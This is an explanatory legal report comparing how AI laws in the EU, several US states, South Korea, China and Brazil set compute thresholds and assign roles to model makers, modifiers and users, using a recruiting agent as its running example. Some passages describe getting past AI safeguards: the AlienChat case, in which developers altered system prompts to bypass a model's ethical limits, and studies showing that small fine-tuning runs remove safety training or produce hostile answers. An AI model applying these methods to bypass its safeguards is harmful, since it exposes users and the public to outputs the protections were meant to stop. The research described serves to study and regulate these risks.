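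Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send regulators summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. In Illinois, the framework duty starts in January 2028, a year after large developers must register.

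The revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties. California's drafters first set the threshold at $100 million and raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together earn more than $500 million. The test also lags behind revenue growth by up to a year. A start-up that earns $200 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, however powerful its models are before then.

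New York's penalties also depend on revenue. The act's penalty clause lets the attorney general seek civil penalties only from a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish a document or report an incident. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue also has to report incidents, but the clause provides no fine if it doesn't.

Companies further down the supply chain are mostly outside these laws. A firm that only uses or hosts someone else's model, or builds applications on it, is not a frontier developer under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

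### New York's abandoned rule on distilled models

New York's governor signed a broader version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its definition of frontier models covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. The definition also covered smaller models made from them by knowledge distillation, which A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

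The March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the whole original article, and the new definition does not mention distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that lawmakers removed both the distillation rule and the dollar-cost test. The developer of the larger model still has duties for that model, but a smaller model distilled from it is now a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

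### South Korea, Brazil and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a separate category for very large models, often called high-performance AI. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a model falls into this category only if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations, it represents state-of-the-art technology, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Eichen gives the compute figure in operations per second, which is a unit of speed, but the Korean test concerns the total number of operations.

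There is some doubt about which legal text contains the rule. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the decree that the president signed on 21 January 2026 left out the draft's safety provisions. But Eichen, writing after the act took effect, treats the conditions as part of the current framework, and the US government's International Trade Administration lists the same three conditions for exporters. The threshold very likely applies, but a company near it has reason to check the Korean text.

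The Brazilian Senate's bill defines general-purpose and generative AI without a compute threshold. It applies the term "general-purpose" to systems rather than models. A system qualifies if it is based on a model trained on large-scale data and can do a wide variety of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. The bill defines generative AI as a model intended to create or significantly alter text, images, audio, video or code, so a single chatbot can easily fall under both definitions.

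China's interim measures also make no distinction by model size. If a public service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A public chatbot built on a very small model may therefore need registration, while a much larger model that isn't offered to the public doesn't need it under these measures.

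### Three models under every law

Suppose three companies each release a text model that the public can use in all of these places. Their sizes follow from the same rule of six operations per weight per token:

- Model A has 3 billion weights and 2.8 trillion tokens of training data, which makes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Model B has 500 billion weights and 16.7 trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10^25.
- Model C has a trillion weights and 33 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10^26. Its developer and affiliates earned $300 million last year.

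| Law | Model A (5 × 10^22) | Model B (5 × 10^25) | Model C (2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Normally not a general-purpose model, unless unusually capable | General-purpose model, with systemic risk presumed | As B |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Foundation model if broad enough; not a frontier model | Foundation model; not a frontier model | Frontier model; its developer is a frontier developer but not a large one |
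| South Korea AI Basic Act | Generative AI; not high-performance AI | As A | Generative AI; also high-performance AI if it meets the other two conditions |
| China, interim measures | Covered as a public generative service; registration depends on its possible influence on opinion | As A | As A |
| Brazil PL 2338/2023 (bill) | Generative AI; the system is general-purpose if versatile enough | Generative AI in a general-purpose system | As B |
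| Colorado SB 26-189, Texas, Vietnam | Depends on the use or risk of the finished system | As A | As A |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | AI-related technology, with no size tiers | As A | As A |

EU law requires Model B's developer to assess systemic risks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents, but the developer has no frontier duties under the California, New York or Illinois laws. The same is true for any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Model C would cross the US states' threshold, but its developer would have lighter duties until it earns more.

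Model A is harder to classify than the table suggests. With well-chosen training data, three billion weights may be enough for a model to summarise, translate, write simple code and hold a conversation. The Commission treats competent models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP as exceptions. If such models become common, the Commission will have to either lower the threshold or rely on the exception to cover most of them.

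### Compute as a proxy for risk

Legislators use training compute to guess which models have dangerous capabilities, which has practical advantages. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a developer can estimate reasonably easily. A company has to reserve hardware before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use, and a regulator can ask for safety plans before the model exists. Capability tests can't give that much notice, and they also lead to arguments about which tests to use and how hard the testers tried.

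Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares most small companies and universities. California's legislature wanted this, and wrote in one of its findings of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to favour definitions that companies can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Companies can apply a compute threshold early and simply, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because the records are on the developer's own computers.

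The most serious objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less compute. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known example. Its base model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with some allowance for later training, that is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of the American one. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Similar scores on a few tests do not prove that two models are equally capable at everything, let alone equally dangerous, but they do show that training a model with less than 10^25 FLOP does not reliably mean it is behind the frontier.

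Distillation can widen this gap. DeepSeek fine-tuned much smaller open models on R1's answers, and one with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A mathematics contest is a narrow test, and small models tend to know less about the world. Still, a distilled model can stay well below the EU's upper threshold. Suppose Model C is the teacher and generates 100 billion tokens of training text. At about two operations per weight per token, that takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes another 6 × 10^23. The EU counts both amounts, but the total is under a tenth of the threshold because recital 111 does not mention the computation used to train the teacher.

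The count excludes computation at run time. Model B needs about 10^12 operations to produce a token, or 10^15 for an answer of a thousand tokens. If a company has it attempt a hard problem a thousand times, at 100,000 tokens an attempt, it uses 10^20 operations, or 100,000 times as many. This can make a model considerably better at problems where someone can check the answers, such as programming or breaking into computers. The model stays in the same tier because its weights and training total don't change. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and the thresholds do capture that computation because it counts as training.

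A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model yet met South Korea's 10^26 threshold, although the government expected some to do so soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a handful of models above 10^26 in 2026 and cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These counts are all rough because developers often keep their compute figures private. If the projections are close, most models that count as "frontier" under the threshold in 2030 will be well behind the most advanced ones.

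Critics have drawn opposite conclusions about South Korea's compute threshold. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar no bite* treats the threshold, ten times the EU's, as one of several choices that keep the number of regulated companies as low as possible. ITIF wants South Korea to drop compute as a criterion because it does not reliably predict risk, and to have its AI safety institute test deployed models in high-impact sectors instead. Such tests would provide better evidence of actual harm. But because they happen after release, a government that relied on them alone would lose the main advantage of counting compute, which is being able to decide before release who has to prepare a safety plan.

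The laws differ in how much they rely on the compute threshold. In the EU, the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can rebut, and the Commission can also designate models below it. The EU can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, if the Commission has the staff and evidence to do so. South Korea's two extra conditions can exempt a large model that poses little risk, but they can't bring in a small dangerous one, and they leave room for argument over what is "state of the art". The American states use the threshold alone to decide what is a frontier model. Their rule is the easiest to apply, but it can't cover a dangerous model below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, unless the law is changed.

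California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's thresholds itself by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks to them.

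### The model under the recruiting agent

Suppose the recruiting firm's open-weight model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Engineers would probably have called it a frontier model when it came out. In California, New York and Illinois, it is a foundation model but not a frontier model, because its training used only about a third of the compute required. It also falls short of South Korea's threshold. The firm's own fine-tuning adds far too little compute to reach any of these thresholds.

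In the EU, the same model is general-purpose and above the systemic-risk threshold, so its original developer has to notify the Commission and manage the model's systemic risks. If the developer put the model on the EU market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The tier affects what the recruiting firm is entitled to know about the model. The EU requires developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but exempts free and open-source models below the upper tier. With a model trained using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the firm is entitled to documentation of the model's capabilities, weaknesses and kinds of training data. If the firm had picked a free and open-source model trained using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it might have to build a hiring tool without that documentation.

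## Provider, developer, deployer and operator

The recruiting firm can ask the model's maker for documentation only because EU law gives each of them a role. Every AI law assigns duties by role, and the role names are confusingly similar. An employer that uses a purchased tool to rank job applicants is a "deployer" in the EU and Colorado. Lawyers writing in English about South Korea's AI law often use "deployer" to mean a company that supplies AI services to others. Under that law, the same employer is usually a "user" with no duties.

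### Provider and deployer in the EU

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then supplies it "under its own name or trademark". It is also a provider if it puts the system into service for its own use under its own name. The definition applies even if the product is free. If a recruitment agency pays a contractor to build a CV ranker and sells it under its own brand, the agency, not the contractor, is the provider.

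Under Article 3(4), a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. An employer that buys the finished recruiting agent becomes a deployer when it starts using the agent on applicants. One company can be both a provider and a deployer. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, an article on a German law blog, gives the example of a business that builds an agent on someone else's model and uses it internally under its own name.

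Providers have the heavier duties. For a high-risk system such as the recruiting agent, the firm must manage risks, test the system, write technical documentation and report serious incidents to the authorities. The employer must follow the firm's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and inform the firm and the authorities of serious incidents. A rejected applicant can also ask the employer what part the system played in the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* traces this right to Article 86. The firm's and the employer's high-risk duties start in December 2027, but the firm must already design the agent so that applicants who deal with it directly learn that it is an AI.

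The vocabulary varies even within the EU. "Operator" is the Act's collective name for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. But in the German version, a deployer is a *Betreiber*, which dictionaries translate as "operator". The Commission's 2021 draft used "user" for the same party.

### Why a private person is not a deployer

Someone who has an agent telephone a restaurant to book a table is using an AI system under their own authority, but they are not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Digitalisierung & Recht applies this to xAI's agent Grok Bot, which has been able to make phone calls for its American users since 4 November 2026. If a private person in the EU used such an agent for their own calls, the AI Act's duties would stay with the provider, regardless of xAI's terms of service on user responsibility.

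The exception depends on the activity, not the person. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, it no longer applies when the same person uses the agent for a club or association. A self-employed plumber whose agent calls customers is also a deployer.

Hiring someone to work at home is harder to classify. A parent who asks an agent to rank six applicants for a babysitting job is running a household, which sounds personal, but is also choosing an employee. If the use counts as personal, the rejected applicants have no deployer to ask for an explanation. The agent's provider may not have the duties for high-risk systems either, if it sold the agent as a general assistant and never intended it for recruitment.

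### Developers and deployers in the American states

Colorado's definition of a developer includes anyone doing business in the state who sells, leases or licenses a covered decision tool, anyone who makes a component meant for one, and anyone who deliberately changes another product so that it becomes one. A reseller that writes no software is therefore a developer. But the main documentation duty applies to a tool "developed by the developer", so a company that only resells tools can argue that it doesn't owe employers this documentation.

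The maker of a general open-weight model is not normally a developer under Colorado law, because it did not design or market the model for decisions about individuals. Even a company that makes a component for automated decisions is not a developer if someone builds it into a covered tool without the company's "actual knowledge".

A deployer is a person doing business in Colorado that "deploys" a covered tool. The 2024 act defined "deploy" as "to use", according to MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*. The act that replaced it doesn't define the verb, though "use" is still the natural reading.

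Developers and deployers both have to keep records for at least three years, but neither has to test the tool or report an incident. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so rejected applicants cannot sue under the act itself. The attorney general normally has to give a company sixty days to fix a violation that can still be fixed.

They can sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, where the roles affect who pays. The Colorado General Assembly told courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or agreed. If the recruiting firm sells its agent for ranking warehouse staff and an employer uses it to choose managers, the firm has a good defence. If the employer uses it as advertised, the firm cannot use a contract to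 shift its share of the damages to the employer, because the act voids such clauses.

In Texas, a developer is a person who develops an AI system that someone sells, gives or otherwise provides in the state, and a deployer is a person who deploys one for use there. These definitions closely resemble Colorado's, but the duties differ. Texas mainly forbids developers and deployers to build or use AI for certain purposes, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. The recruiting firm must give documentation to its Colorado customers but not to its Texas customers. Texas also imposes no general duty to test AI systems, although a company that discovers its own violation through testing can use that as a defence. The requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies mainly to government agencies and health-care providers, so a private employer does not have to tell applicants.

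The "frontier developer" in the California, New York and Illinois laws is a different kind of role because a company takes it on by training a frontier model, before supplying anything to anyone. The company owes the public and the state duties concerning catastrophic risk. These laws define no role for a business that buys an AI product, or for the people the business uses it on.

State legislators have also considered roles between maker and user. An early version of a Virginia bill regulated "integrators". MultiState's example is a company that puts another firm's CV-scoring model into its own recruitment software. Virginia's legislators removed the category, and the governor then vetoed the bill. The first version of the Texas legislation included "distributors", meaning sellers of AI systems. MultiState found neither role in any enacted state law. In Colorado, the term "developer" covers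 a company that trains its own hiring model, a company that builds on someone else's, and a shop that sells the result.

### Operators, users and affected persons in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act places its duties on two kinds of "AI business operator". A developing operator develops AI and provides it to others. A using operator offers products or services using AI that a developing operator has provided. A "user" is a person who receives those products or services. An "affected person" is someone whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights the AI significantly affects, in the English wording published by NYCU, a Taiwanese university. The act places no duties on users or affected persons, and it gives affected persons few specific protections.

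The term "using operator" is misleading. It means a company that makes its own service out of somebody else's AI, not one that simply uses AI, as the lawyer 이근우 (2026) explains in the column *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽*. A studio that distributes a film with AI-generated effects is only a user, because the audience receives a film and not an AI. The law firm Shin & Kim classes Wrtn Technologies, which sells writing services based on AI models, as a using operator, and a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora as a user.

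Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) and NYCU both translate the using operator as "AI deployer". This adds to the confusion because the using operator provides AI to others, while a deployer in the EU uses AI in its own work. Most businesses that the EU would call deployers are called users in these translations.

### Is a Korean employer an operator?

An employer that buys a hiring tool and uses it only in-house, unchanged, is ordinarily a user, according to a column by 이근우 published in November 2026, ten months after the final decree took effect. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, also reported that under the draft decree a company using AI to hire would be a user, as would a hospital using it to diagnose and a bank using it to assess loans. None of them would have a duty to explain their use of AI.

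Chang Yeo-Kyoung, who directs South Korea's Institute for Digital Rights, considers this the act's biggest problem. In Kim's interview *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (2026), Chang describes asking a public institution why its AI recruitment program had rejected someone. The institution said only that it had procured the program from another company, which had graded the candidate "B". In the EU, Chang says, the organisation using the tool has to explain itself.

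Some evidence suggests that the act does cover companies' internal use of AI. Littler, an employment law firm, warns that the act may extend obligations to employers whose central AI tools affect applicants in Korea. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes to the rules. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that businesses complain that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI for outside customers. Eichen describes the official guidance as excluding internal use for "experimentation, testing or reference purposes", which could imply that other internal uses are covered.

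Under the definition, an employer that reads a ranking looks more like a user, since it has not provided AI to anybody. Littler says only that duties "may" reach employers. The federation's complaint would also make sense if it came from corporate groups in which one company runs AI tools for the others, because that company does provide a service. In practice, the boundary is still uncertain. Junho Lee, a Seoul lawyer quoted in *Technology* (Mulrenan, 2026), says the scope of entities covered causes more confusion than anything else in the act. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports similar criticism from November, along with complaints that victims lack a clear procedure for redress when an AI acts by itself and causes an accident.

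The recruiting agent illustrates the uncertainty because it both ranks applicants and writes to them. According to 이근우, a company that lets customers question a chatbot becomes a using operator because the AI reaches them directly. An employer whose applicants can exchange messages with the agent might become one for the same reason. An employer that receives a ranked list and writes its own emails would remain a user.

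If the employer is a user, compliance depends almost entirely on the recruiting firm. The firm is a developing operator because it turned a general model into a hiring tool. It is probably also a using operator, since it supplies the finished service, and Eichen confirms that one company can hold both roles. Its agent is likely to count as "high-impact AI", the act's category for AI that can seriously affect safety or rights in listed fields. The list includes employment assessments, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). 이근우 (2026), in another column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, distinguishes a program that corrects typing errors in CVs from one that scores and ranks applicants. The second program can still do harm if a manager merely signs off its ranking.

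The firm must therefore test the agent, manage its risks and keep documents for five years. It must also tell "users" in advance that the product uses AI, but the users here are employers, who already know this. Nobody has to tell applicants that an AI ranked them, although a label on the agent's AI-written emails might reveal that AI had some part in the process. Nobody has to report incidents involving the agent either, because the duty to report safety incidents within 24 hours applies only to developers of the very largest models.

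When a separate company runs the service, the enforcement decree lets that company, the using operator, rely on the developing operator's risk management, explanations and user protection if it makes no major change. The using operator must be able to prove that the developing operator took these measures. But the developing operator only has to "make efforts" to supply the necessary material, so 이근우 advises companies to secure it by contract. Colorado's equivalent rule is stricter, since a developer there "shall make available" its documentation.

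Members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would add AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management to the high-impact category. The category would then cover more tools, but this change alone would not make an employer an operator. Another bill would have developing operators add machine-readable labels to AI-generated content and using operators add labels that people can see.

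### China and the AlienChat case

China's interim measures define a generative AI service provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. A model company without an app can therefore be a provider, even if its customers' apps display all the replies. Providers are responsible for generated content as its producers, and must deal with illegal content and report it to the authorities. A person or organisation that uses the service to generate content is a "user". The measures apply only to services for the public.

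The term "technical supporter" comes from separate Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", which includes software that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. Under these rules, in force since January 2023, a technical supporter is an organisation or individual that provides technical support for a deep synthesis service. It has to manage its training data and regularly review its algorithms, which it may also have to register. A company that supplies a model to an app through an API could be a provider under the interim measures and a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules. The app's maker could be a provider under both.

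Neither set of rules specifies precisely how to divide the blame when an app built on someone else's model produces something illegal. A criminal court in Shanghai has had to consider that question in the case of AlienChat, an "emotional companionship" chatbot. Two people whom the press calls Wang and Li created it in 2023, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). They did not train its model. Cao (2026), in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*, describes the app as based on a third party's overseas model.

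Police detained Wang and Li in April 2024, after explicit content came to light. By then AlienChat had 116,000 registered users, and the 24,000 who subscribed had paid more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. In September 2025 the court convicted both of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to eighteen months. China Daily identifies them as the app's developer and its operator.

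The court's reasoning depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app's maker sends to the model along with a user's messages. According to HaystackID, a legal services company, the court found that Wang and Li had written and altered these instructions to get around the model's ethical limits. Because the instructions weakened the model's safeguards and the two made money from the result, the court held them responsible for what the chatbot wrote. HaystackID interprets the ruling as placing responsibility on whoever controls the prompts and configuration.

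That reading may be too broad. The two defendants had deliberately circumvented safeguards, so the verdict does not show what would happen to an app maker whose ordinary instructions produced obscene replies by accident. The model's overseas maker was not a defendant, and the court could convict the two without deciding whether the maker shared the blame. They were also convicted under criminal law, not the interim measures.

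The conviction is not final either. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court began hearing the appeal on 14 January 2026, then adjourned to wait for expert opinions on technical issues, according to a defence lawyer cited in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). The case was still under appeal on 15 April, according to Cao. If the experts find that the model would have written much the same material without the altered prompts, the trial court's reasoning will be harder to defend.

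### Brazil's "AI agents"

The bill that Brazil's Senate approved uses "AI agents" as its collective term for developers, distributors and deployers. The term covers people, companies and public bodies, not agent software. The recruiting firm, which sells agent software, would itself be an "AI agent" under the bill.

Brazil's bill defines a developer as anyone who develops an AI system, or commissions one, in order to market it or use it in a service under their own name or brand. This is close to the EU's definition of a provider. A distributor makes a system available for a third party to operate. A deployer (*aplicador*) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, which can include configuring it, maintaining it or supplying it with data. As in the EU, an individual's purely private use is exempt. A reseller that has not changed the system would be a distributor in Brazil but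 a developer in Colorado.

### Four parties under every law

The table shows the role of each party in the running example. The model maker trained an open-weight model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm fine-tuned it lightly and sells the recruiting agent, and the employer uses the agent as sold. The last column covers the duties to test the agent, inform the applicant that an AI is assessing them, and report an incident involving the agent. Testing the underlying model does not count as testing the agent, because a model maker can check thoroughly whether the model helps with cyberattacks without learning how the finished agent treats older applicants.

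| Law | Model maker | Fine-tuning firm | Employer | Applicant | Duties that no party holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Affected person | None from 2 December 2027; until then, testing, informing the applicant about the ranking, and reporting |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Normally none | Developer | Deployer | Consumer | Testing and reporting |
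| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developer, if the model alone counts as an AI system | Developer | Deployer | None | All three |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | None for this model | None | None | None | All three |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developing operator | Developing operator, and probably using operator | Ordinarily a user | Affected person | Informing the applicant, and reporting |
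| China, interim measures | Provider, if it offers the model as a public service | Provider, if the agent counts as a public service | User | None | All three if the agent is not a public service; otherwise informing the applicant about the ranking, and testing unless the service needs a security assessment |
| Brazil PL 2338/2023 (bill) | Developer, if the model counts as a system | Developer | Deployer | Affected person | None if the Senate's text becomes law; all three today |
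| Japan AI Promotion Act | Business that develops, supplies or uses AI | As the model maker | As the model maker | None | All three |
| Vietnam Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developer | Developer and provider | Deployer | Affected person | Depends on how Vietnam classifies the agent's risk |

Colorado's and South Korea's laws have nearly opposite gaps. Suppose the agent marks down applicants who took several years off work to raise children. In Colorado, a rejected applicant will learn that the agent played a part, but nobody has to look for the bias beforehand or report it to the attorney general if they find it. In South Korea, the firm should have looked for such problems, but the applicant may never learn that the firm used an agent. An applicant who doesn't know about the agent is unlikely to complain, so the firm may not hear about a bias that its tests missed.

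In the EU, the gap until December 2027 is easy to overlook because the agent's emails must already make clear that an AI is writing. An applicant who reads them may still not know that the same agent ranked them 212th.

Employers in California, New York and Illinois are still bound by other laws, although the cells for those states are empty. Illinois civil rights law requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in recruitment. New York City forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year. China's data protection law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them. These rules apply to the employer because it is hiring someone or processing personal data, so being only a "user" of AI does not exempt it.

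## Fine-tuned models and modified systems

Companies seldom use an AI model exactly as its developer released it. They fine-tune it, write standing instructions for it, connect it to their own data or sell it under a new name. After each change, a regulator needs to know whether responsibility for the product stays with the original developer or passes to the company that made the change.

EU law has separate tests for changed models and changed systems. The model test depends mainly on how much compute the change took. The system test depends on what the changed product is for and whether the change affects its compliance with the high-risk rules. A company can become a provider under one test and not the other. The recruiting firm is the provider of a high-risk system because it built and sells a hiring tool, but its fine-tuning was too small to make it the provider of the model inside.

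### The EU's one-third rule for models

Recital 97 of the AI Act states that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how big a change must be to create one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as a practical indicator, so a modifier normally counts as a provider if its change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

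The rule applies only to companies that act independently of the original developer. When a developer retrains its own model, or hires someone to do so, the Commission treats the result as the same model and the developer keeps its duties. The outcome is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API. The customer supplies the examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission would judge such cases one by one. It says control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often favor holding the developer responsible.

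The threshold is a fraction because training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute. Training a trillion-weight model on a billion tokens of case law takes a thousand times as much compute as training a billion-weight model on the same tokens. A fixed threshold would therefore have classed companies that adapt large models as providers, but not companies that make the same change to small ones.

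If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original model took, and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for the original model's tier. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation, and that it expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

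This limit does not apply to the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all of those duties.

### The thresholds in numbers

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens. A modifier who knows that figure becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^26 FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-thirtieth as much.

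| Further training of this model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the known threshold | Share of the fallback threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | 0.00006% | 0.0018% |
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | 0.006% | 0.18% |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | 6% | 180% |
| 17 trillion tokens | 10^26 | 102% | about 3,060% |

Most companies that adapt a model to their own business are in the first two rows. The recruiting firm's run of 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP was one five-thousandth of the threshold for its model.

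Developers can also calculate compute from hardware, using a European Commission formula that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its top speed would need about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP, which would cost some $110 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Reaching the fallback threshold would cost a little under $4 million, which many start-ups could afford.

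A modifier who knows less faces a stricter test, which seems odd, but the fallback applies only when the modifier can't make an estimate. The developers of many open-weight models publish the number of weights and training tokens, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The fallback therefore mainly affects models whose developers keep these numbers secret. A company that trained such a model on another trillion tokens could take on the full set of safety duties just because the developer wouldn't disclose one number, though the strict default at least gives modifiers a reason to ask for it.

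The gap can be even wider for models below the upper tier. If an original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the training compute is known, and the fallback is one-ninetieth of that.

### What a small amount of fine-tuning can change

The one-third rule can miss small training runs that make a large difference to a model. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason for longer.

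That run used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the Commission's hardware formula, again assuming half speed. Alibaba had trained the original on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for becoming a provider was 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred thousand times what the researchers used. The competition has only thirty questions, and the original training had probably given the model most of the ability it later showed. Still, someone who downloaded both versions would have found the fine-tuned one much better at mathematics.

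Changing a model's safeguards can take even less training than changing its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow programming task answered with insecure code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Microsoft researchers reported in *A one-prompt attack that breaks LLM safety alignment* (February 2026) that further training with a single prompt could undo the safety training of fifteen models.

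Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals, but there is some evidence that it can't as easily add knowledge or skill that the original lacks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's own open-weight model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. The danger of a model whose refusals have been removed therefore depends mostly on how capable the original was, and open models have become far more capable since 2025.

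The compute threshold is therefore reasonably good at finding companies that have added a great deal of new ability through extensive training. It is very poor at finding those that have removed safeguards, even though a change in systemic risk is one of the three things the Commission wants it to indicate. Lowering the fraction would not solve this, because the *s1* run used about one three-hundred-thousandth of the original model's compute, and a threshold low enough to include it would include almost every company that fine-tunes a model. Rerunning the original developer's safety tests on the modified model would be more informative, but somebody would have to pay for the tests and decide which modifiers must run them.

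The original developer is responsible for the systemic risks of its model, including the risk that others will strip its safeguards. The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that it can foresee the effect of smaller ones. A developer can test how easily fine-tuning removes an open-weight model's safeguards before releasing it, but can't stop anyone from removing them afterward.

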